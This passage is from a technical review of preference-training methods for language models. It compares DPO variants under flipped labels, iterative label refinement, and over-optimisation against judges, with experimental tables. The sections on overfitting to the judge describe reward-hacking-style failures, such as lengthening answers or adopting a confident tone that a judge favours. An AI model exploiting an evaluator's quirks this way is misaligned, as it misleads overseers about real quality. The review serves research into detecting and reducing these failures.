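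With unlimited data, this balance leads DPO to the right percentage. With limited data, the model can fit both groups of labels by memorising which pairs belong to each. Wang and colleagues make a similar point, that the pairs DPO weights most heavily are often mislabelled. In SFT, a flipped label only adds one more mediocre target, which gets no extra weight for contradicting what the model has learned about quality.

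### Conservative and robust DPO

Two changes to the DPO loss try to allow for flips. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ be the ordinary loss for a pair, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of $1-e$. At a flip rate of 20%, it stops widening the gap at 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO would widen it forever. This limits memorisation but adds to the shrinkage caused by the flips, because the labels already understate the preference and the loss discounts them again. In the three-summary example, the log-odds of A over B would fall from 0.57 to 0.34.

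Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. The terms from flipped pairs cancel, so with unlimited data the log-odds return to 1.00 and 2.00.

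According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. The correction also adds a constant $e/(1-2e)$ to the weight of every pair, so training never stops pushing the two answers apart. At 40% flips the constant is 2, twice the largest weight possible in ordinary DPO. When a pair is mislabelled, its full weight pushes the answers in the wrong direction.

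Both losses assume that labels are flipped at random, that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, and that the developer knows $e$. In practice, developers have to try several values of $e$. Neither loss can correct a labelling model's preference for long answers, because that preference makes the chance of a wrong label depend on the answers' lengths.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews completed by GPT-2 Large. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive of two completions as better, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, reviews from the model trained with robust DPO averaged 0.99 out of 1 on the classifier, the same as with DPO on correct labels. With the flipped labels included, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, after dipping to 0.72 at 400 steps, and conservative DPO reached 0.83. Robust DPO probably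 matched the result from correct labels without 25 times the data because positive and negative reviews are easy to tell apart.

Wang and colleagues use a different correction:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the implicit rewards and $\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. They call the method Unbiased DPO (UDPO). Its weight is close to zero when the model strongly disagrees with a label, so training largely ignores labels that look like flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues began with the same loss, apart from a constant, but set it aside because its average differs from that of the clean loss. This isn't a serious objection, because with unlimited data and the right flip rate, the correct preferences still minimise the loss.

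### Experiments with artificial flips

Gao, Alon and Metzler found in 2024 that trained models get worse as the share of wrong preference labels rises. Two studies from July 2026 ran similar tests with newer methods. Both randomly flipped some human-supplied labels, so they measure tolerance for artificial noise, not the effect of an AI judge's own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned two small models on only the preferred answers. They then trained each model on preference pairs in which they had flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, and GPT-5 compared each resulting model with its SFT version. The table gives the win rates for Reddit summaries.

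| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, 0% | 20% | 40% | Qwen-3-1.7B, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 67.2% | 60.5% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 72.4% | 70.2% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% | 84.6% | 83.0% | 71.3% |

Ordinary DPO's decline is close to what the simple theory predicts. When differences in reward are small, flipped labels multiply DPO's log-odds by about $1-2e$, the same factor as for SFT's shift. That leaves 60% at a flip rate of 20%, and 20% at a rate of 40%. The Llama model's lead over a 50% win rate fell from 22 points to 15 at 20% flips and 6 at 40%, so it kept 66% and 27% of its lead. The Qwen model kept 64% and 19%. DPO held up better on dialogue, where the Llama model's win rate fell from 85.4% to 69.8% at 40% flips.

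DPO never performed worse than its SFT starting point, even after Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, which already contained some errors. But they didn't train SFT on the flipped pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise would hurt SFT less than DPO.

Robust DPO's advantage is harder to interpret because it was already nearly 14 points ahead on the Llama model before anyone added flips. The original human labels contain errors, so the correction may have helped from the start. The extra weight robust DPO puts on every pair may also have made up for weak training. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels and Wang and colleagues added no flips, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.4% with DPO, 72.1% with robust DPO and 74.3% with UDPO. Those gains could also reflect either noise in GPT-4's labels or stronger training.

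Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same kinds of data with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped, and had GPT-5.1 compare each method with ordinary DPO. At 20% flips on Reddit summaries, robust DPO won 45% of the comparisons and lost 13%, while conservative DPO won 14% and lost 36%. Robust DPO therefore did better than ordinary DPO in both studies, and the conservative version showed little benefit in either. The results differ for IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap. IPO easily beat DPO on summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests, but in Qu and colleagues' tests it lost about half the comparisons, won only 10% and tied the rest. Settings such as beta evidently affect these rankings a great deal.

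Qu and colleagues also tried to identify which labels were wrong. Their method gives each pair a weight and adjusts the weights so that the model ranks two answers the same way after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. With 20% of labels flipped in the summary data, correct pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41 on the summary data, and 0.52 and 0.50 on dialogue. Wrong labels are harder to detect when they are more common and detection would help most, because the model used to detect them has learned from the same bad data.

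### Flips in AI labels

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) took AI-judge labels from UltraFeedback and flipped 5% to 30% of them. Their method treats every label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie. It compares the current model's agreement with the label to the model's average agreement to estimate how plausible each possibility is. It then trains towards the labelled preference, the opposite preference and no preference, in proportion to how plausible each seems.

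In a test of models trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a reward model compared each method's answers with those of a DPO model trained without added label flips. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of the comparisons with 5% of labels flipped, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. Dr.DPO, which reduces the influence of unreliable pairs, fell from 51.3% with 5% flipped to 33.8% with 30%. The test had only 80 questions, so a win rate could easily be off by five points or more, and the higher rate at 20% surely doesn't mean that PLC-DPO benefited from the extra flips.

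PLC-DPO had also won 66.9% on the same questions with no added flips, which means much of its advantage came from something other than undoing flips. GPT-4's original labels may contain enough errors to explain this. But the method overestimates how many labels are wrong. On a larger Qwen model, it put 27% of its weight on reversal when the added flip rate was 5%, and 47% when the rate was 30%. Because it compares each pair with the average, it tends to treat pairs with below-average agreement as suspect even if their labels are correct. Treating them this way may simply keep the model from becoming overconfident.

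PLC-DPO can treat a pair as a tie, which helps when the two answers are close in quality. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the data with pairs whose answers had received equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer one answer in every pair, even when the choice is arbitrary. Filtering pairs by score gap, as Song and colleagues and the developers of LLM-jp-4 did, is a simpler way to avoid this problem.

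### When the chosen answer is false

Some biases reward errors. A judge may prefer a confident claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the bare answer "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* introduces F-DPO, which uses GPT-4o-mini to mark every answer as factual or not. If only the chosen answer contains invented information, F-DPO swaps the pair before training. These swaps correct the data, unlike the flips in the benchmarks. During training, when only the rejected answer contains invented information, F-DPO also subtracts 100 from the gap in log-probability that DPO measures, so the pair keeps at least half its maximum weight until the gap has grown by 100.

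Five of the seven models in the study gave invented answers more often after standard DPO than before training. After F-DPO, six gave them less often than before training, but Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and evaluated the results, which may exaggerate the improvement. The researchers also added invented answers to the data and balanced the types of pair, so the share of misordered pairs probably differed from that in an ordinary dataset.

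SFT on only the chosen answers would still have trained the model to reproduce the invented claims. Its advantage is that it trains the model on a false statement as one text among many, whereas DPO also trains the model to prefer whatever distinguishes the false answer from the true one. That difference could be a confident tone, which the model would then use elsewhere.

A separate reward model is another possible defence. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match a reward model's scores instead of the raw labels. This method did about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased. It can help only to the extent that the reward model hasn't learned the same bias.

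### Using comparisons to repair the SFT data

Errors in the SFT data can also carry over into DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added poor answers, written by GPT-2 Large before fine-tuning, to the SFT data for a film review task and left the preference pairs unchanged. After DPO, the affected model scored well below a model with clean SFT data when both were the same distance from their reference models. Their scores converged only after DPO had moved both models far from those references. A poor SFT model therefore needs large changes, which are risky when the preference labels are also unreliable.

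Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt studied this combination in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2025). They had a small model supervise a larger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people. They trained the small model on half of a dataset with correct answers, then had it write the SFT targets for the other half. A second version of the small model, trained to pick the better of two answers, served as the judge. The tasks were school-level maths problems, database queries and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

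After SFT on the small model's answers, the larger model did better than the small model on every task, though much worse than a model trained on correct answers. DPO on the small judge's verdicts then gave little or no further improvement, and sometimes made the model worse.

When the researchers instead used a perfect judge, labelling the maths pairs by comparing answers with the correct solutions, DPO improved the SFT model, and smaller betas worked better. With the small judge, a small beta was harmful and only a suitably large one helped. This differs from the ideal result for randomly flipped labels, where DPO at a beta of 0.1 lost almost nothing. Limited data could explain the difference, and so could errors that follow a pattern, since a small model is likely to repeat the same reasoning mistake.

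Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt therefore used the judge's comparisons to improve the SFT targets. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), works as follows:

1. Split the SFT data into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it wasn't trained on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing target.
4. Replace a target when the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the data in a round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
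5. Fine-tune the original base model on the updated data.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in targets it has trained on, while its answers to new prompts are more likely to improve on the existing targets. Starting again from the base model also means that errors learned in one round don't stay in the weights. In the terms of the SFT-DPO comparison, ILR is a form of SFT on selected outputs, with the old target and the new answer as the two candidates.

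The table gives accuracy on the maths problems when the 2B model supervised the 7B model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR led DPO by less than a point after one round but by nearly four points after four, mostly because ILR improved while DPO declined. ILR also did better in the other three settings. Robust DPO had done very well with artificially flipped labels but did not help here. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt point out that it assumes random errors, while the small judge's errors were systematic. The SFT targets were also wrong, and no correction to the preference loss can fix that.

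The way ILR uses the judge's comparisons seems to matter, and not just which answers the judge compares. ILR may have given the judge an easier job than DPO did. The judge had learned to tell correct answers from those of an imperfect small model, and in ILR it again compared a small model's answer with another one, whereas in DPO it compared two answers from the larger model. To test whether this explained ILR's lead, the researchers ran DPO on pairs of a new answer and an existing target, as in ILR. This reached 34.8% after four rounds, still three points behind ILR. Training on the two halves separately to generate the DPO pairs didn't help either.

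The judge was unreliable but still useful for choosing which targets to replace. When the researchers replaced the same share of targets without consulting it, performance fell on every task. The new answers alone therefore don't explain the gain, even though the larger model is better than its teacher. VERI-DPO's verifier was similarly useful for choosing pairs despite its many false alarms.

How accurate the judge must be to improve the data depends on how good the new answers are, although the ILR paper says that picking the better answer more than half the time is enough. Suppose 30% of the proposals would correct a wrong target and 10% would spoil a correct one. The judge then improves the data if it is right more than a quarter of the time. If the percentages were reversed, it would have to be right more than three-quarters of the time. ILR should therefore work best where the student's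 answers are clearly better than its targets, and may achieve little when those targets came from a much stronger teacher, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. ILR trains three models in each round, and in the simulations it considered only new answers that differed enough from the old ones, such as those with a different final number. For DPO, the researchers kept only the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident. Without that filter, DPO's accuracy after one round was 32% instead of 36%. They report a single learning rate for DPO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test PPO, or the combination they suggest of several rounds of ILR followed by DPO.

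They repeated the experiment with labels from people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker described a random forest, a machine learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps, and another worker later replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR improved the model more than DPO did, according to GPT-4o. This time the researchers tuned DPO, trying several betas and confidence thresholds.

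The human study is weaker evidence about wrong labels than about poor targets. Its results most resembled the simulations with unreliable SFT data but good comparisons, probably because people can compare two everyday answers fairly well even in a hurry. Workers also chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the gains may not continue for long.

ILR's results are consistent with the flip benchmarks, in which DPO still beat its SFT starting point at a 40% flip rate. The benchmark models started from SFT on answers that people preferred, and the added errors were random. In ILR's simulations, the same small model supplied both the SFT targets and the verdicts, so the judge was likely to miss the mistakes that the student had copied. Developers who use one AI model as both teacher and judge could face the same problem.

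## Overfitting to the pairs and to the judge

Even when most of the labels are right, a model can fit them too closely. It may overfit to the particular pairs in its training data, learning details that don't help with new prompts. It may also overfit to the judge, learning habits that carry over to new prompts but that the judge rates more highly than people would.

A developer can detect overfitting to the pairs by holding back some pairs and checking whether the model ranks them as well as the ones it trained on. More pairs usually reduce it. Neither step helps with overfitting to the judge. The held-back pairs carry the same judge's labels, so a model that has learned the judge's quirks will rank them well, and more labels from that judge will reinforce the quirks. Only a different evaluator, or people, can reveal the problem.

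In SFT with one target per prompt, the loss reaches zero only when the model has memorised every target word for word. On new prompts, such a model tends to reuse stock phrases and give less varied answers. A target's log-probability cannot rise above zero, which limits how far SFT can fit the pairs. DPO has no such limit, because the log-probability of a rejected answer can fall indefinitely, widening the gap between it and the chosen answer.

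SFT also teaches a model the judge's preferences, but only to the extent that the selected texts show them, which may be why FeedSum's SFT models copied so much. DPO can push a model beyond anything in the data, as when Geng and colleagues' model went from six headings to 81.

### Why beta can stop working

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation for DPO's growing margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge that prefers one answer to another 80% of the time implies a reward difference of $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the judge always prefers the same answer, the implied difference is infinite. The ideal DPO model divides this difference by beta, the strength of the KL penalty, but the result is still infinite however large beta is, so the model never writes the losing answer.

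Preference data usually look perfectly consistent because most datasets contain only one verdict per pair. The recorded share of wins is then 100%, even if the judge would choose differently one time in five. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on an example with three answers and one consistent verdict on each pair. At every beta they tried, DPO ended up always writing the top answer. They also found that DPO pushes the probability of an answer to zero if it never wins. Most rejected answers in real datasets never win, because they appear only once and lose.

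A separate reward model gives some accidental protection against overfitting, because developers usually keep it from fitting the labels perfectly. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still works. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

The proposed remedy is IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation). DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which treat an improvement from 99% to 99.9% as equal to one from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 100%, so even an answer that always wins has a limited value. This leads to the loss

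$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \frac{s(y_w) - s(y_l)}{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the implicit reward from the DPO loss, so $h$ is the amount by which training has widened the difference in log-probability between the chosen answer and the rejected one. The DPO loss uses the same gap $h$ and keeps falling as $h$ grows, whereas the IPO loss falls until $h$ reaches $1/(2\beta)$ and then rises. At a beta of 1, the target gap is 0.5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 1.6. At a beta of 0.1, the target is 5 and the factor is 148. If two answers start out equally likely and the judge always prefers the first, the ideal IPO model writes the first answer 62% of the time at a beta of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.1. The ideal DPO model writes it every time at either setting.

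Conservative DPO also stops at a finite gap. With one label per pair, IPO has the drawback of aiming for the same gap whether the chosen answer is far better or barely better. Because IPO controls only the gap, both answers can still lose probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with three or four possible answers and left tests on language models to later work.

### Getting worse during the first pass

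In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured a related failure in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label data for a second, imperfect reward model. Optimising too hard against the imperfect model can lower the score the gold model gives, which is known as over-optimisation. SFT on best-of-n answers imitates the same selection, so it is exposed to the same problem, though n limits how far the selection can optimise.

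DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on the human-labelled Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the SLiC pairwise loss at seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With small betas, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

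The models were getting worse before they had seen any pair twice, so the simplest kind of memorisation cannot explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the small number of answers that the pairs cover, which lets training move probability to answers outside the pairs. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability this way in a toy problem with a single pair of sequences.

They described the rise and fall with a formula from the earlier work on reward models:

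$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. When both constants are positive, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and any further movement makes the model worse. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the existence of a peak. Developers can't calculate the peak in advance because they need results from trained models to estimate the constants.

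IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO, and the largest model showed little or none with IPO. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately with all three losses.

For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in ranking the pairs predicted its win rate. Falling probabilities for the chosen summaries were not a clear warning sign either, because win rates at first improved as those probabilities fell and declined only after they had fallen further.

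Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that DPO can raise the probability of an answer that was never judged, even when training appears to be working. They sampled 500 replies to "11 × 12 = ?" from a very small Qwen model and used five correct replies as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected. DPO made the correct replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the model's most likely reply, which was in neither group. If such a reply is wrong, DPO strengthens a mistake that the model already tended to make.

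### An experiment that could not detect bad labels

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, tested several of these ideas on a chat model. They started from Zephyr-7B and used 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers, a human preference and a preference from GPT-4-Turbo. They trained the models for two or three passes, with a default beta of 0.1. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. Each score is the mean of four runs.

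Zephyr-7B scored 6.753 before DPO. DPO raised the score to 6.994 with GPT-4-Turbo's labels but lowered it slightly to 6.722 with human labels. The researchers call the original model the SFT baseline, but they didn't fine-tune it on the chosen answers, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT would have gained from the same judgments.

GPT-4 might have favoured a model trained on labels from its own family, so three people compared 160 pairs of answers from the two DPO models without knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels 63 times and the other model 46 times, with 51 ties. This agrees with GPT-4's ranking, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

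Devanathan and colleagues checked for overfitting by recording the training loss and the MT-Bench score at four points in each run. Each cell gives the loss, then the score.

| Method and labels | One quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, GPT-4-Turbo | 0.212 / 6.809 | 0.037 / 6.859 | 0.024 / 6.813 | 0.018 / 6.994 |
| DPO, human | 0.283 / 6.638 | 0.057 / 6.744 | 0.038 / 6.728 | 0.031 / 6.722 |
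| DPO, human, tuned beta | 0.539 / 6.969 | 0.505 / 6.919 | 0.253 / 6.981 | 0.219 / 7.184 |
| IPO, GPT-4-Turbo | 11.796 / 6.578 | 5.959 / 5.244 | 4.056 / 4.781 | 3.231 / 5.125 |
| IPO, human | 14.775 / 6.669 | 9.322 / 4.677 | 6.648 / 5.874 | 5.415 / 5.484 |
| IPO, human, tuned beta | 0.577 / 6.919 | 0.368 / 7.056 | 0.274 / 6.953 | 0.241 / 7.113 |

A DPO loss of 0.018 means that the average gap in implicit reward was at least 4. At a beta of 0.1, this equals 40 in log-probability, so training had multiplied the odds of a typical chosen answer over its rejected one by more than $10^{17}$. The IPO argument predicts such runaway margins, but the score did not fall.

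The paper is inconsistent about whether this counts as overfitting. In the abstract and conclusion, Devanathan and colleagues write that DPO did not overfit on either set of labels. In the results, they write that it did overfit on human labels at the default beta, and that tuning beta fixed this. The evidence for overfitting is a 0.022 drop in the score between the halfway point and the end of training, which is too small to show whether DPO overfit. They trained on all 5,240 pairs, so they could not compare the loss on training pairs with the loss on held-out pairs, and they concede that their test may not have been sensitive enough.

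The higher loss with a tuned beta is also misleading, because the tuned value of 0.00625 allows far more movement than 0.1. By the same calculation as before, a loss of 0.219 with the tuned beta means an average log-probability gap of at least 225, compared with at least 35 before tuning. The tuned model therefore seems to have moved further from its starting point, and it scored higher.

IPO did much worse than DPO at the default beta, even though it was meant to prevent overfitting. The next table shows scores for models trained on only part of the data. It includes two larger datasets, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). The SHP data is 100,000 pairs of Reddit comments that people had voted on.

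| Method and labels | 25% of data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, GPT-4-Turbo | 6.788 | 6.878 | 6.756 | 6.994 |
| DPO, human | 6.819 | 6.897 | 6.544 | 6.722 |
| DPO, human, tuned beta | 6.959 | 7.181 | 7.038 | 7.184 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 7.384 | 7.306 | 7.419 | 7.225 |
| DPO, SHP | 6.122 | 6.244 | 6.438 | 6.441 |
| IPO, GPT-4-Turbo | 6.953 | 6.766 | 5.741 | 5.125 |
| IPO, human | 6.928 | 6.692 | 6.300 | 5.484 |
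| IPO, human, tuned beta | 6.878 | 6.722 | 6.981 | 7.113 |
| IPO, UltraFeedback | 6.344 | 6.756 | 5.853 | 6.813 |
| IPO, SHP | 6.419 | 6.466 | 6.469 | 6.200 |

With GPT-4-Turbo's labels, IPO's score fell from 6.953 on a quarter of the data to 5.125 on all of it. More data would not normally cause overfitting, so a poor choice of beta is a likelier explanation. The same beta has a different effect in IPO's loss than in DPO's, and tuning it raised IPO's score with human labels from 5.484 to 7.113, close to DPO's 7.184. (Another team, discussed below, chose a beta of 0.1 for DPO but 1 for IPO after preliminary tests.) Using less data also meant fewer training steps, which would limit the damage from a poorly chosen beta.

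Finally, Devanathan and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs:

| Method and labels | 0% flipped | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, GPT-4-Turbo | 6.994 | 6.956 | 7.013 | 7.081 | 6.984 |
| Conservative DPO, GPT-4-Turbo | 6.994 | 6.733 | 6.313 | 6.372 | 5.456 |
| DPO, human | 6.722 | 6.759 | 6.731 | 6.703 | 6.584 |
| Conservative DPO, human | 6.722 | 6.559 | 6.284 | 6.344 | 5.378 |
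| DPO, UltraFeedback | 7.225 | 6.872 | 6.691 | 6.403 | 5.928 |
| Conservative DPO, UltraFeedback | 7.225 | 6.484 | 6.050 | 6.325 | 5.797 |
| DPO, SHP | 6.441 | 6.453 | 6.272 | 6.244 | 5.664 |
| Conservative DPO, SHP | 6.441 | 6.425 | 5.963 | 6.403 | 5.616 |

The first row is unconvincing evidence of robustness. Labels carry no information about which answer is better when 50% of them are flipped, yet the model trained on them scored highest. With 75% flipped, most pairs train the model to prefer the answer that GPT-4-Turbo rejected, and it still scored 6.984, only 0.01 below the model with correct labels. So GPT-4-Turbo's preferences apparently did not cause the rise from 6.753. Further training on chat answers may have helped regardless of the labels, or the difference may be noise.

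This also weakens the paper's other conclusions from the 5,240 pairs. A test that cannot distinguish correct labels from mostly reversed ones can hardly show whether human or AI labels are better, or whether DPO has overfitted to them. The problem was probably the small dataset rather than MT-Bench, perhaps because its paired answers differed little in ways that MT-Bench measures. With UltraFeedback, flipping 75% of the labels lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.225 to 5.928, well below the starting model's.

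Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in nearly every comparison at the default beta. After tuning on human labels with 5% flipped, the two scored almost the same, at 7.063 and 7.078.

### Comparing new answers as the model changes

One way to avoid overfitting to a fixed set of pairs is to keep replacing them. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, write two new answers at every training step. The judge, the much larger PaLM 2-L, compared them in both orders, and the small model trained on the result before writing its next pair. They used a third model, Gemini Pro, as the evaluator to reduce the risk of a model scoring well by fitting its judge.

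On Reddit summaries, DPO with a fixed set of human-labelled pairs improved at first, but its win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, by which time it had gone through the same pairs several times. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. Human raters preferred the online version in 64% of comparisons and the fixed-data version in 8%. Guo and colleagues used the best model from each run, so the late drop alone can't explain this gap. Online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their fixed-data counterparts by similar margins.

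Fresh answers were only one of the differences. The fixed pairs also came from other models and had human labels. Runs with smaller judges suggest that the judge mattered a great deal:

| Judge for online DPO | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against fixed-data DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% |

When the judge was no larger than the model being trained, online DPO still beat the SFT model easily but lost to DPO trained on the fixed human-labelled pairs. Fresh pairs are evidently not enough without a good judge. Zhang and colleagues' multilingual tests support this, since generating new pairs during training brought no benefit.

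Fresh pairs also do not protect against overfitting to the judge. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to favour "helpful and very short" answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the human quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the SFT model's 3.19. This responsiveness is useful if the instruction expresses what the developer wants. But the model would learn an unintended preference just as readily, and unlimited new labels give it more chances to do so.

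### Requiring several models to agree

Newer work tries to make DPO more cautious without collecting new data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduced PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization). PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each, using a DPO loss adjusted to produce slightly smaller margins. The combined model weights each possible answer based on the lowest probability that any of the adapted models assigns to it, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale.

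Suppose one model gives a strange answer a probability of 0.30 and a sensible answer 0.40, while another model gives them 0.01 and 0.35. Ignoring the correction, each answer's weight is the lower of its two probabilities, so the combined model is 35 times as likely to write the sensible answer. It can generate answers without calculating every weight, by drawing an answer from a single model and accepting it with a probability that depends on the other models. This takes longer when the models disagree.

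DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover everything a model might write well, because an error about any rare answer could lead the model towards it, whereas PEPO's requires good coverage only of the good behaviour it is trying to match. PEPO's proof applies to a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, but Barla and colleagues also report consistent improvements over DPO for three models with seven or eight billion weights and one with 34 billion. They note that adding an SFT term to DPO can provide a similar guarantee, if the developer has a model whose likely answers are well covered by the preference data. The SFT term therefore has a theoretical justification besides keeping up the probability of the chosen answer.

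PEPO should work much better against quirks of particular pairs than against a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge favours confident answers in every subset, all the adapted models will learn to favour them, so their agreement will not reveal the bias.

### Why answers get longer

Answer length is the most familiar example of a model overfitting to its judge. Both AI and human evaluators tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds little. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found that answers kept getting longer during DPO training after their quality stopped improving.

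Preference optimisation can easily make a model's answers longer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so its answers average about 100 tokens. Halving that chance makes an answer that is 40 tokens longer about 22% more likely relative to the shorter one. The gain on any one pair is small, but the change helps on every pair where the judge chose the longer answer, and it doubles the average length. SFT carries less of this risk because it pulls the average length towards that of its targets. In *SLiC-HF*, adding a pairwise loss lengthened the summaries much more than SFT on the best of eight did.

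Rafailov and colleagues checked how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it better for smaller models and for models that a larger beta kept closer to the reference model. They suspect that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest pattern in the data. A larger beta may therefore limit the overall change while making length a bigger part of it.

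They also added a length correction to the loss. Summaries did better in length-adjusted comparisons, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Length is only one of the features a model can exploit. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, online DPO produced much longer answers, but human raters scored them higher than other methods' answers of the same length, so extra length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

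### Evaluators related to the teacher or judge

Over-optimisation is easiest to miss when the evaluator favours the same kinds of answers as the judge. Sharma and colleagues expected that using the same model as judge and evaluator would favour DPO. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a larger bias towards SFT when the evaluator had generated the SFT answers.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the "student", was fine-tuned on each set of answers. Both large models then compared the two students' answers on two tests of general helpfulness. Preference leakage is the extent to which a judge favours a student related to it, in this case the one trained on its answers. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it.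 The leakage score is the average of this percentage for the two students.

For DPO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then only chose between pairs of sampled answers. The researchers also tried putting four example answers in the model's prompt without training it on them.

| How the student learned | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average leakage |
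|---|---|---|---|
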